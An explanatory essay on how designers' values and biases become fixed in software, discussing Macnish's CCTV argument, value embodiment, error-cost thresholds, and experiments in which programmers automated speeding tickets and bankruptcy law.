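# How designers' values become fixed in software, and what inclusive design can do about it

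## What does it mean to say that values are frozen into code?

Software follows rules that people wrote, or patterns that a computer found in data that people gathered. In both cases, people made choices that reflect values. A value is something people consider good or important, such as privacy, fairness or efficiency, and use to judge between options. Since at least the 1990s, writers on computer ethics and surveillance have argued that designers' values stay in the software and continue to govern people who had no say in them. "Designers" here means anyone whose choices shape what a system does, including programmers, managers, clients and the people who write the rules that the software applies.

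One proposed defence is inclusive design, in which designers look for the people they are likely to leave out and change the system so that it works for them. Whether this is a good defence depends on how designers' values get into the software. Later writers on this point quote a sentence from *Unblinking Eyes* (Macnish, 2012), a philosophical paper about closed-circuit television (CCTV). Macnish says several commentators had already made the point that "the values of the author, wittingly or not, are frozen into the code", which in effect institutionalises those values.

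### From the camera operator to the programmer

The argument starts with human camera operators, who have too much to watch. In 2011 Worcester City Council had one employee to watch up to 100 monitors. Operators therefore have to choose whom to watch, and there is some evidence that they choose by stereotype. Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong observed 25 operators at three British sites in 1995 and 1996. Teenagers made up less than 15% of the British population but 39% of the people the operators chose to watch, and 65% of those they watched for "no obvious reason". Macnish is cautious about relying on these figures, which were already 15 years old and came from only three of hundreds of control rooms.

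Macnish warns that when code replaces a human operator, the prejudices of the person who wrote the code may replace the operator's. This is a reply to the philosopher Emrys Westacott, who had pointed out that a speed camera, unlike a traffic officer, does not respond to a driver's race, sex or manner. Macnish argues that a computer system follows its code, and the person who wrote that code may be as prejudiced as any operator. An operator's prejudice affects only the people who come into that operator's view, while a prejudice in the code affects everyone under the system. Code institutionalises a value in the sense that the system applies it to everybody and it persists without anyone choosing it again.

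Macnish's point about reach seems right, and one could put it more strongly. Twenty-five operators have different prejudices, so a person whom one of them dislikes may walk past another unnoticed, whereas a single program applies the same bias at every camera. The preceding step, from a prejudiced author to prejudiced software, is weaker because Macnish does not measure how often an author's prejudice survives into working software.

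Software can also pick up prejudices that its programmer doesn't hold, because programmers rely on other people's research, data and earlier code. Macnish imagines Cleptopolis, a city of 10,000 people with 5,000 shoplifters, including all 2,000 of its teenagers. The camera operators have a grudge against teenagers and film them more than anyone else. A programmer trying to describe how shoplifters behave has to work from that footage, and ends up describing how teenagers behave. The finished system catches the 2,000 teenagers and misses the other 3,000 shoplifters, but it looks like a success because everyone it picks out is a shoplifter.

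### Walking speeds in Riyadh and Canada

Macnish follows the toy example of Cleptopolis with one closer to real engineering, software by Jan Sochman and David Hogg that is meant to tell an abandoned bag from one left with a friend. To do this, the software must work out which people in a crowd are together. Sochman and Hogg adapted the Social Force Model, published by Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár in 1995, which treats walkers as if forces were pushing and pulling them. Destinations and companions attract each walker, while strangers and stationary objects such as walls repel them. The software uses these four influences to predict who is with whom.

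But people do not all walk alike. The mean walking speed was 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada, according to a 1988 study that Macnish cites. Other studies found that Germans and Indians tolerate different distances in dense crowds, and that elderly people in Singapore walk considerably more slowly than other adults.

Macnish gives no cut-off for abnormal speed, but an invented one shows why this matters. Suppose a programmer measures pedestrians in Canada and treats any speed within 15 metres a minute of their mean of 84 as normal, a range of 69 to 99. The average pedestrian in Riyadh, at 65, would count as abnormal. If the programmer had measured pedestrians in Riyadh instead, the normal range would be 50 to 80, and the average Canadian would count as abnormal. Neither population is inherently abnormal, and the result depends on where the programmer chose to measure.

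The effect would be less direct in the baggage software, where walking speed matters through its influence on the repulsive forces. Macnish worries that a range of forces suited to middle-aged Western men might not suit women, the elderly or people from elsewhere. The software could then fail to recognise two non-Western travellers as companions, treat a bag that one leaves with the other as unattended, and raise an alarm.

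The example shows how a narrow assumption could do harm, but nobody had observed this happening. Macnish did not test the software, and says in a footnote that the example is purely illustrative and not a criticism of Sochman and Hogg, who had built their system for use alongside a human operator. The differences in walking speed have been measured, but Macnish only thinks it likely that attitudes to personal space also differ by age and sex.

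It also raises the question of what the programmer would have frozen. A mistaken belief about how people walk is not a value, and it need not come from implicit bias, an automatic association or preference that a person may not notice or endorse. A programmer with only Canadian data may have no feelings about Saudis and may just never have thought of them.

The value enters when someone decides how wide to draw the range. In another of Macnish's invented cases, healthy terrorists on their way to destroy a plane almost always walk at 60 metres a minute. Software that looked for that pace would miss a terrorist with a limp. Extending the range to everyone at 60 or slower would catch the limping terrorist but also flag many innocent slow walkers. Studying pedestrians can't settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Somebody has to decide, and the code then applies the decision to everyone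 who passes the camera.

### How the claim hardened

Macnish presented the "frozen" sentence as a summary of other people's work and cited three sources for it. The earliest, Agre's *Surveillance and capture* (1994), contrasts two ways of thinking about privacy: the familiar picture of someone watching, and what Agre calls capture, in which organisations rearrange an activity so that computers can track it as it happens. For example, if a toll road's system records only entering a stretch of road, leaving it and paying, a driver who gets lost and doubles back pays like any other, because the system has no category for being lost. *Sorting Things Out* (2000), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, examines classification systems, including the international classification of diseases and the racial categories of apartheid South Africa. The third source, a 2002 chapter by the sociologist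 David Lyon, discusses surveillance as a way of sorting people into categories that then affect how others treat them.

All of these works bear on the idea that a system's categories reflect somebody's point of view, but none of them is a study of how programmers' prejudices get into programs. Agre's concern applies even when the programmer isn't prejudiced and only needed the activity to fit the machine.

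The sentence then appeared in *The ethics of algorithms* (Mittelstadt, Allo and colleagues, 2016), a widely used review that sorted ethical concerns about algorithms into six types, and later in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship* (Mittelstadt, 2021), a report for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Macnish had written that commentators "noted" the point, that an author "may" be prejudiced, and that Westacott's picture of the impartial machine might hold for some systems though not for all. The 2021 report omits the words about commentators and introduces the quotation with "As a result". A few lines earlier, it cites Macnish among the sources for a much stronger statement, that AI systems "unavoidably make biased decisions".

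Mittelstadt defends "unavoidably" by arguing that a design reflects its designer's values if only because the designer preferred it as the best or most efficient option. This is hard to deny, since a programmer who picks one sorting routine over another because it runs faster has acted on a value, efficiency. But on this reading the claim is true of all software because it is so weak, and a fast sorting routine is not biased in any sense that should worry people. To go further and call a design biased, we need a definition of bias.

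### Three sources of bias

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain people or groups in favour of others, as *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) explains. This definition excludes random faults and systems that treat people differently for good reason. Friedman and Nissenbaum then divided bias by its source, and the CCTV cases include an example of each kind.

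*Pre-existing bias* predates the system and comes from society or from individuals with a large say in the design. The Cleptopolis footage is an example, because the operators had a grudge against teenagers before anyone wrote any code. According to Simon and colleagues, this kind of bias mostly enters a system unintentionally.

*Technical bias* comes from the limits of the tools, or from trying to turn something qualitative into numbers and rules. Macnish describes a program that raises an alarm when a person bends down near a car for some time, because car thieves do that. But people also bend down to tie a shoelace or during a coughing fit. If a lung disease makes some people stop and cough far more often than others, the program will repeatedly flag them, because its designers had to turn "acting suspiciously" into something a computer could detect.

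*Emergent bias* arises while a system is in use, usually some time after its designers have finished. It appears when knowledge or cultural values change and the system does not, or when the users differ from those the designers assumed. Friedman and Nissenbaum write about users, but the idea also applies to people whom a system judges. For example, a walking-speed range that worked tolerably in a Canadian shopping centre becomes biased when someone uses it at Riyadh airport.

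The sentence about the author's values covers less of this list than it seems to. It fits pre-existing bias when the bias is the author's own. It fits the Cleptopolis footage poorly, since the grudge there belonged to the operators, and it hardly fits the rule about bending down. For emergent bias, "frozen" is exactly the right word, but "values" is doubtful because the author's values may have been unobjectionable when the work was done. The harm comes from the code staying the same while the people who encounter it change.

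### Where the remedy came from

Macnish's main recommendation is partial automation, in which a computer filters the footage and a human operator decides what to do about it. The computer does not get bored, and the operator can recognise a coughing fit. Macnish does not conclude that programming teams should be more inclusive, and it is less certain that partial automation would reduce prejudice. An operator may notice that the software repeatedly singles out the same sort of person, and report it. But an operator who shares the software's prejudice will not notice, and one with different prejudices may overrule the software because of them. Macnish adds that operators may grow complacent and approve whatever the computer suggests.

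The same paper suggests that prejudice may be easier to remove from code than from people, because one correction can reach the entire system overnight. This fits poorly with the idea that values are "frozen", as does a later review from the Oxford group behind the 2016 paper. *The Ethics of Algorithms*, by Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, holds that algorithms are not ethically neutral but also stresses how malleable they are. Developers can keep reprogramming an algorithm after release, as Google does with its main search algorithm, to the point where outsiders cannot keep up with the changes. The metaphor is therefore wrong if taken literally, but a weaker version holds, in which a value stays in force until someone notices it and decides to change it. Why this so often fails to happen is a separate question, as is the dispute among philosophers over whether software itself can have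 values or only the people around it can.

In 2021, Mittelstadt introduced inclusiveness by adding a sentence directly after the quotation from Macnish. It says that inclusiveness and equity "in both the design and usage of AI" are "thus key" to combating implicit biases. A footnote credits the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health, published that year. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI*, a web version of the chapter, prints the two sentences together without the footnote or Macnish's name, so its readers would naturally take the second sentence as a conclusion drawn from the first.

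The remedy does not quite follow from the claim about frozen values. That claim covers values of every sort, held "wittingly or not", but the remedy targets implicit bias in particular. A programmer who knowingly ranks speed above privacy has no implicit bias to combat. And a programming team of any composition could have been misled by the Cleptopolis footage unless somebody asked who had pointed the cameras.

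Macnish recommended that designers avoid the walking-speed problem by modelling groups from a wide variety of cultures and ages and of both sexes, especially for places such as airports. This would broaden the data, but it would not require anyone from those groups to take part in the design.

The Council's committee on bioethics has since moved towards deliberately building values into software. The Council of Europe's *Report on the Application of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2024) describes governance as embedding human rights in AI technologies and orienting development towards protecting those rights from the outset. However, the same report says that it does not focus on AI development.

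"Inclusiveness and equity in design and usage" also combines two things that a team could achieve separately. Inclusiveness in design is about whom the designers consult or consider, while equity in usage is about whom the system works for. To decide who should count in either case, it helps to distinguish intended users from stakeholders. The intended user is the person the designers had in mind, who may differ from the people who end up using the system or being judged by it. A stakeholder is anyone the system affects, either directly, by using it, or indirectly, without using it. Simon and colleagues note that designers frequently neglect people who do not use a technology, and that thinking about indirect stakeholders is meant to correct this.

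The intended user of the baggage software is the security operator. Travellers are indirect stakeholders, who never use the system but may find a guard standing over their luggage because of it. A team that asked only what its users needed would consult the operators but not the travellers.

Suppose a more careful team interviews travellers from 30 countries, but the client, who fears a missed bomb more than a false alarm, insists on a setting that flags slow walkers anyway. The design process was inclusive, but the system is inequitable. Another team might consult nobody, but count false alarms separately for travellers of different ages and origins, find a gap, and adjust the model until it closes. Its system would work about equally well for everyone, even though the design process wasn't inclusive. A list of participants is enough to check whether a design process was inclusive, but checking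 whether the system is equitable requires counting the alarms at the airport.

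## Can software have values, or only the people who make and use it?

Suppose a clinic's online registration form requires every patient to choose "male" or "female." A patient who is neither has to give a false answer or leave the form unfinished. The receptionist may think this is silly, and the programmer may have copied the field from an older form without thinking about it, but every patient still gets the same two options. Philosophers of technology disagree about whether the form itself can have values or only people can. The answer affects whom to hold responsible and what to change.

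### Robert Moses's low bridges

The best-known argument that objects can have values is about bridges. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner described some 200 low overpasses on Long Island, some with as little as nine feet of clearance at the curb. Robert Moses, who directed much of New York's public building from the 1920s to the 1970s, built them over his parkways, which were landscaped roads for pleasure driving. According to Winner, Moses wanted them low so that buses could not pass. Poor and black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would then have trouble reaching the public beach at Jones Beach, and the bridges would continue to keep them out long after people stopped wondering why they were so low.

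Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced Winner's story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro had it from two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, remembered the order to build low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, remembered stopping on the parkway to measure a bridge and finding it only eleven feet high at the curb. Only Shapiro could say anything about what Moses intended, and Joerges knew of no earlier source.

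Joerges also doubts that the bridges had the effect Winner described. Parkways throughout the United States excluded buses and trucks, apparently with one exception near Washington, so Moses could hardly have admitted buses however high the bridges were. A railway had run to Long Island since 1877, and ordinary roads ran beside and across the parkways. Black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by many routes, yet Jones Beach stayed white, which suggests that something other than the bridges kept them away.

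The story has not been disproved, though. The planning historian Thomas Campanella compared the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with 20 on other parkways of the time. Moses's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, so custom alone does not explain their height. The ban on buses did not make low bridges pointless either, because repealing a ban is far easier than raising 200 bridges. But Campanella's measurements, like Koppelman's, do not show Moses's motive. Joerges called the story "counterfactual", but in *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), his reply to two critics, he denied having set out to disprove Winner's account.

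The doubt matters because, according to Joerges, the bridges are Winner's only immediately plausible example of someone deliberately building a social effect into an object. Winner also made softer claims, such as that a society cannot have nuclear power and keep its democratic forms. The clinic's form would be like the bridges only if somebody had wanted to keep non-binary patients out. If a programmer merely copied an old field, nobody intended that, but the patients are no better off.

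### The case for neutrality

In *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"; Values in and/or Around Technologies*, Joseph Pitt (2014) defends the opposite view, that technology is morally neutral and only people and their actions are good or bad. As Heyndels points out, philosophers seldom defend this view explicitly, but Pitt is a clear exception.

Pitt challenges people who say that technology has values to show that this is more than a figure of speech. The drawings for a bridge give a height in feet, and the code behind the clinic's form contains a list with two entries, but neither contains an opinion about bus passengers or gender. On the view that technology is neutral, the opinions belong to whoever specified the list and to the managers who keep using it.

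The view that software is neutral has the merit of keeping responsibility with people. A manager who tells a patient that "the system won't allow it" is making an excuse, because people at the clinic chose the system and could replace it. But this view is worse at explaining what happens at the reception desk. A receptionist who would gladly record a third option can't if the software lists only two, and anyone trying to predict how the next patient will fare would learn more from that list than from the opinions of everyone at the clinic.

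A defender of neutrality can answer that a locked door also stops people regardless of who is standing beside it, and nobody says the door has values. That is a fair objection, and it suggests that the disagreement is partly about the word "have", since nobody in this debate thinks that a form cares about gender. The two sides still disagree about whether "a value in the software" can mean something definite enough to be useful.

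### Values that designers intend and achieve

The philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes propose that an object embodies a value if its designers made it to serve that value and proper use of it does serve the value because of how they designed it. Both conditions are necessary, so a privacy setting that leaks users' addresses does not embody privacy, even if its designers sincerely meant to protect people. A spreadsheet does not embody fraud when embezzlers use it to keep false accounts, because nobody designed it for that purpose. A privacy setting that works still embodies privacy when a user turns it off.

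Both conditions are required so that the reasons for approval or disapproval lie in the object itself. Good intentions alone are a fact about the designers, and a bad outcome may be due only to misuse or bad luck.

If the designers of the clinic's form allowed only two options so that the laboratory's software could pick the right reference range for blood tests, and this works for most patients, then the form embodies something like patient safety. It does not embody the exclusion of non-binary patients, which nobody intended. If the programmer copied the field without thinking, the form embodies no value concerning gender.

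This conflicts with Macnish's claim that an author's values enter code "wittingly or not". A value that enters unwittingly was never a design aim, so on van de Poel's account the software does not embody it. The half of Macnish's claim that matters for implicit bias therefore fails by definition. Dropping the condition of intention would avoid this, but the spreadsheet would then embody fraud, and every object would embody whatever its worst user could do with it.

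Defenders of the account reply that design continues after release. People keep changing a system and its instructions, and once a harm occurs regularly, the designers have a duty to design against it. Until they meet that duty, the form is better described as failing to embody fair treatment than as embodying unfairness.

I would call this half an answer if the form's first complaint were also its last, but complaints tend to accumulate.

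Suppose that forty patients have complained and the manager has decided that a new field would cost too much. The manager has now knowingly kept the two options, but did so to save money, so still nobody has designed the form to exclude people. Van de Poel and Kroes's definition works well for checking whether a system fulfils a value that somebody has announced, but it is much less help in finding harms that everybody knows about and nobody wanted.

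In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Catherine Stinson (2022) avoids the difficulty by separating who is responsible for a bias from where in the system the bias is. Knowing that the programmer meant well helps us judge the programmer, but it is little help in judging whether the form is biased.

The embodiment account also applies to AI systems. On this account, an AI system includes software agents, the coded rules that govern them, ordinary equipment, the people involved and the rules those people follow. A system can embody a value because of only some of these parts. But an agent that learns may drift away from a value its designers built in, so they have to keep checking it. Also on this account, software agents have no intentions and so cannot embed values, which leads to an odd result for code written by an AI model. If a model reproduces the two-option field from its training examples and no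 person thinks about the field, the form embodies no value concerning gender, even though it turns away the same patients as before.

### Values that appear in use

Batya Friedman and colleagues developed value sensitive design, a method for studying people's values and providing for them throughout the design of a technology. They hold that values lie in the interaction between a technology's features and its users. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021), in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, quote the principle that "values are not embedded within a technology; rather, they are implicated through engagement".

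This differs from Pitt's neutrality because the features still matter. Friedman and David Hendry use the term "value suitabilities", which Simon and colleagues explain as a design supporting some values and activities more readily than others. A compulsory field with two options suits a clinic that sorts its patients into two groups. How much harm it does depends on how the clinic uses it. If staff use the answer only to choose between "Mr" and "Ms" on letters, a non-binary patient gets an irritating letter. If they use it to assign beds, the patient may end up on the wrong ward. If the receptionist can overrule the form, there may be little harm.

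Even alphabetical order, which seems free of values, may do harm in the wrong setting. Stinson describes how Toronto-area school boards used it in 2020 to assign online pupils to virtual classes. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, and the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started two weeks late. Stinson once supervised an exam where alphabetical order had grouped together about 80 students whose names began with Z, all but one of them Asian. Nobody lost anything there, because every hall had the same desks and paper. The rule did harm in the schools because teachers were scarce and the boards used it to decide which pupils would wait for one.

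The effects of software can also depend on how people use it when its designers have good aims, as in San Francisco's school system. In 2011 the school district began using a matching algorithm to assign pupils. Families ranked the schools they wanted, and the algorithm combined their rankings with the schools' priorities and the number of places. The district hoped to make access fairer and classrooms more racially mixed. By 2018 the schools had become less diverse, many were more segregated than their neighbourhoods, and the school board voted to redesign the system.

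To find out why, Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents, analysed 128 online posts and examined the applications of 4,594 children who were about to start kindergarten. The algorithm's designers had assumed that families would know what they thought of every school and rank the schools honestly. But some families had less time than others to find out about schools, some schools were too far away, and parents who distrusted the system tried to outwit it. The interviews provide little evidence about the poorest families, because only one of the 12 parents who gave their details reported a low income, and all 12 households included a graduate. The fall in diversity also does not prove that the algorithm caused it. But the study shows how a system can depend on behaviour that its designers had no good reason to expect.

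Whether the San Francisco system embodied equity depends on what counts as proper use, since its designers intended equity. Robertson and colleagues blame the designers' assumptions. This is more convincing than saying that the algorithm was sound and families used it badly, because a design is at fault if many families lack the time to use it properly.

The interactional view has its own weakness because designers must make decisions before anyone has used the system. Looking for value suitabilities helps, but the Toronto boards could have studied alphabetical order for a long time without thinking of late-arriving teachers.

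### Does every preference count?

Mittelstadt argues that a design reflects values because its designer preferred it as the best option. This argument is too broad to settle the dispute, since it applies to a fast sorting routine as much as to the clinic's form. It also reveals little about the designer, because two programmers with opposite politics may prefer the same routine.

Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, draw on a distinction between epistemic values, which concern how well a model matches the world, and non-epistemic values, which are moral, social or personal. A programmer who prefers the more accurate of two models may be acting only on an epistemic value. Mittelstadt's argument shows that designers act on values of some sort, but the worry about values becoming fixed in software is mainly about moral and social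 ones.

Some philosophers of computing use a stricter test. A program counts as having values if two equally skilled designers who agree on the facts, but disagree about what is good or bad, would have reason to build it differently. They would have no such reason with a routine that puts names in alphabetical order, because a list of names has only one correct order. The clinic's form does count, since a designer who thinks it important that non-binary patients can answer truthfully has a reason to add an option. The actual programmer need not have thought about any of this, so the test allows for values that enter unwittingly.

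### The cost of being wrong

The test gives its clearest result when software has to act on uncertain evidence. Richard Rudner made the underlying argument about science in 1953. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Suppose a program reads medical scans and flags patients who may have a disease. For each patient, it calculates the probability p that the disease is present. It can flag a healthy patient, which is a false alarm (false positive), or pass over a sick one, which is a miss (false negative). Let c_FP measure how bad a false alarm is and c_FN how bad a miss is, and suppose that correct decisions count as zero on the same scale.

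If the program flags the patient, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. If it does not flag the patient, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × c_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN), and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

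The right-hand side is the threshold, the score above which the program should act. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, it is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% chance of being ill. Flagging them all produces about 80 false alarms, and flagging none produces about 20 misses. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the program should flag no one. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, 20 misses are as bad as 180 false alarms, so the program should flag everyone, even though the scans and probabilities are the same.

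Collecting more scans can't settle how bad each kind of error is. A hospital can count how many biopsies found nothing and how many missed tumours proved fatal, but those counts don't determine how many frightening biopsies are as bad as one death. Economists can put a price on both, but somebody then has to judge whether the prices are right. People may also reasonably weigh the errors differently for different purposes. A doctor looking for a dangerous but treatable disease will usually accept many false alarms to avoid a miss, while a researcher counting infected cells may worry more about false positives, because later studies will build on them.

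The formula is a simplification. It changes if treating a sick patient has drawbacks of its own, and even the right threshold will produce bad decisions if the program's probabilities are wrong. In both cases, choosing a threshold still requires comparing harms.

A programmer can't avoid weighing misses against false alarms by declining to choose. Leaving the threshold at 0.5, or setting it to minimize total mistakes, treats the two as equally bad, even if the programmer doesn't believe they are or has never considered it. Software can therefore apply a ranking of harms to thousands of patients even though nobody holds that view. This supports Macnish's phrase "wittingly or not" better than it supports "the values of the author".

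Such choices can also be hidden in low-level components, far from the final decision. One way to estimate the volume of blood in a heart is to count the pixels in a scan that are brighter than some cut-off. Noise in the image blurs the edge between blood and muscle, so a higher cut-off gives a smaller volume. For a borderline patient, that could change the diagnosis. The formula above does not give the cut-off directly, since brightness is not a probability, so programmers commonly pick a value that seems reasonable. Others may then reuse the component without knowing whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate the volume.

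### Who supplies the costs?

The program could instead report the probability and leave the decision to a doctor, or include a setting that lets the doctor choose which mistake to avoid. Both options often make sense, but they give the doctor control over only the final threshold. The brightness cut-off is still part of the calculation that produces the probability, and in a screening programme that handles tens of thousands of scans, doctors cannot weigh the harms of each kind of mistake for every scan.

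In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson distinguishes three ways of understanding the title question. The crudest is whether algorithms are just mathematics applied to purely factual data, so that we can explain what they do without mentioning human values. Johnson thinks the answer is obviously no. The public is divided on the related question of bias. In a 2018 Pew survey that Johnson cites, 40% of respondents thought algorithms could make decisions free from human bias, and 58% thought they would always reflect it.

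Johnson traces disputes about software that predicts reoffending to older arguments such as Rudner's. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that American courts have used. As Simon and colleagues recount, journalists at ProPublica found in 2016 that it overestimated the risk posed by black defendants and underestimated the risk posed by white ones. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, answered that the program's predictions were about equally accurate for defendants of every ethnicity. The two sides disagreed about whether equal overall accuracy was enough when one group suffered more of the false alarms, so better data would not have ended the argument.

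The values that end up in software may not be the programmer's own, because a client or a legislature can decide how bad each kind of error is. If a health ministry decides that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the programmer works out a threshold of 0.1, and the software applies the ministry's judgement even if the programmer privately thinks it is wrong. The ministry counts as a designer too, so this is still a designer's value, though whether the ministry has the right to set it is a separate question. More often, a client asks for something like "few false alarms, but don't miss anything serious", which doesn't specify a ratio, so the programmer has to choose the number.

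## How does a programmer's interpretation become a rule?

Even a law that states an exact number leaves the programmer a great deal to decide. Suppose a town council sets a limit of 55 miles an hour on one road and hires a programmer to issue speeding tickets automatically. A sensor records each car's speed once a second. One driver goes at 58 for 30 seconds and stays below the limit for the rest of the trip. The number of tickets depends on what the code counts:

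| What earns a ticket | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 55 | 30 |
| Each reading above 55, with a sensor that takes ten readings a second | 300 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 55 | 1 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 55, if one reading in the middle drops to 55 | 2 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 60 | 0 |

At $100 a ticket, the driver could owe anywhere from nothing to $30,000. The council voted for a limit of 55 and never discussed any of this.

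### From the limit to the ticket

Before writing any code, the programmer needs to know what the tickets are for. If the council wants to punish every breach, 30 tickets may seem right. If it wants people to slow down, one is probably enough. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, used speed-camera records covering more than a million cars to study how drivers responded to tickets. Receiving a ticket cut the speeding rate by a third and repeat offences by 70%, while a higher fine had only a limited further effect. A higher fine is not quite the same as 30 tickets, but the result suggests that the other 29 would do little for safety. They would, however, raise money for the town, and a council that wants the money may not tell the programmer.

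Next, the programmer must choose what to measure. The council limited how fast people drive, but the program has only a list of readings. Suppose the programmer averages them over a minute to smooth out sensor errors. If our driver goes 52 for half a minute and 58 for the other half, the average is 55, and there is no ticket. Averaging lets a driver avoid a ticket for a short lapse on an empty road, but it would do the same for someone who raced past a school for ten seconds and then slowed down.

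The program also needs categories, and they may not match the ones people use. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) describes red-light cameras that could look up a car's number plate and mail the ticket to its registered owner. Such a system has a category for owners but none for drivers, so a man who lends his car to his sister gets the ticket when she runs a red light. The programmer could add a camera that photographs every driver's face. Choosing between a few misdirected tickets and photographing everybody involves weighing fairness against privacy, and a programmer who uses the owner's address because it is already in the database makes that choice without considering it.

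Deciding what counts as one speeding offence is difficult. If the program issues one ticket for each unbroken run of speeding, a bump in the road that produces a single low reading can turn one offence into two. The programmer can fix this by ignoring gaps shorter than ten seconds. But then a driver who brakes for nine seconds and speeds up again has committed one offence, while one who brakes for eleven has committed two. In practice, the ten-second cutoff is now part of the town's traffic law, though only the programmer knows about it.

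Traffic enforcement also involves exceptions. Most police officers allow drivers 5 to 10 miles an hour over the limit before they consider a ticket, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Some red-light cameras have a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. An officer at the roadside can also listen to an explanation, such as a passenger needing to get to hospital. Hartzog and colleagues point out that the designers of an automated system have to make all such decisions in advance. If they didn't allow for the hospital trip, the driver gets a ticket and has to appeal.

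A program's default is what it does in a case nobody provided for, and it can do as much damage as a bad rule. Hartzog and colleagues imagine a robotic car that crawls along a freeway at 15 miles an hour because a repair crew forgot to take down an electronic speed limit sign. A ticketing program that relied on the same sign would fine every other driver on the road. The programmer could make the program ignore any limit that seems too low for a freeway, but it would then also ignore a real limit of 15 while the crew was still at work.

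### Fifty-two programs for one commute

Lisa Shay, John Nelson and Gregory Conti of the US military academy at West Point and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog tried this with programmers. They presented the experiment in 2013 as *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* and later published it as a chapter of *Robot Law*. They recorded a commuter's speed for about an hour from a Toyota Prius's on-board computer and prepared a second dataset of the speed limits along the route. Then they asked 52 programmers, working separately, to write software that would find the violations and issue mock tickets.

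The programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, and they had two weeks. Some were told to implement "the letter of the law". Others worked from a detailed specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy.

*Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit, so the toy example's range from 0 to 30 is not far-fetched. *Can We Harness AI?* (Beyer, 2023), an article for the law school where Hartzog now teaches, gives figures for two of the groups. The driver rarely exceeded the limit during the 66-minute drive, and never by more than 10 miles an hour. The group told to follow the letter of the law issued 498 tickets, while a group told to implement the "intent of the law" issued one.

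Beyer gives a single figure for each group, although every student wrote a separate program, so we can't see how much the results varied within a group. If the car recorded its speed once a second, 498 readings above the limit would add up to a little over eight minutes. Looking back at the experiment, Hartzog and colleagues add that the route never had more than two police cars on a given day and often had none.

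The gap between 498 and one is less surprising than it seems because the two groups had different instructions. A single phrase in the instructions, which a manager might add in an email without much thought, can make a large difference. Whoever chose between "letter" and "intent" had more influence over the driver's bill than anyone who wrote the code. The result does not show that two programmers with the same instructions would differ by a factor of 500.

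The researchers concluded that the code executes without bias but already contains the programmer's "human filter (or 'bias')". They use "bias" more loosely than Friedman and Nissenbaum, whose definition requires unfair discrimination against some people or groups. A program that issues 498 tickets treats every driver alike. The students mostly put interpretations into their programs, which most of them had to invent because nobody had written a speed limit with a sensor in mind.

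The program that issues the most tickets is not necessarily the most faithful to the law. During the drive, the car went over the limit on hills even though the driver had set the cruise control to the limit, so a strict program fines people who are trying to comply. Practical Ethics also asks whether legislators who make speeding an offence regardless of intention assume, or even hope, that the police will miss most of it. If they do, they may have set the fine for a driver who gets caught once in hundreds of trips. Catching that driver every time would make the punishment far heavier than anyone planned, even though the wording of the law stayed the same.

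The students seem to have noticed this. When the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, the students said no. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), a report of the talk, mentions one exception, a student who said yes, provided that she could give herself a backdoor.

### One bankruptcy law, fifteen tools

Legal scholars commonly advise people who want to turn law into software to choose laws with predictable outcomes and to put a lawyer on the team. They consider income tax a good candidate because officials have little room to reach different results. *Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik et al., 2024) tested both pieces of advice on the same piece of American bankruptcy law.

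In bankruptcy, a court can cancel many of a person's debts, but some kinds survive. The excerpt that Escher and colleagues chose lists three of them: debts from fraud and similar wrongs, child support and alimony, and student loans. However, a court can cancel student loans if repayment would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt needs a separate decision. For example, a woman who owes both child support and a student loan must keep paying the child support, but the court may cancel the loan.

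Fifteen teams had up to five hours to write a web tool that asked people about their debts and told them how the law applied. Five teams had one computer scientist, four had two, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. The computer scientists were advanced students or recent graduates with some industry experience, and the legal experts were second- or third-year law students.

Only two of the fifteen tools gave correct and complete advice about the three kinds of debt. The other thirteen were wrong about the part of the law on which courts agree. Some told people, in effect, that they could escape a debt from fraud by taking out a student loan. Others stopped asking questions once a user reported owing child support, so the woman with two debts would never have learned that she might be able to get rid of one.

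The advice to choose a clear law therefore didn't protect these teams. A rule can be clear to judges and still confuse someone reading it for the first time in an excerpt. The computer scientists spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law online, while the law students spent about 31. One computer scientist said the task seemed "very simple".

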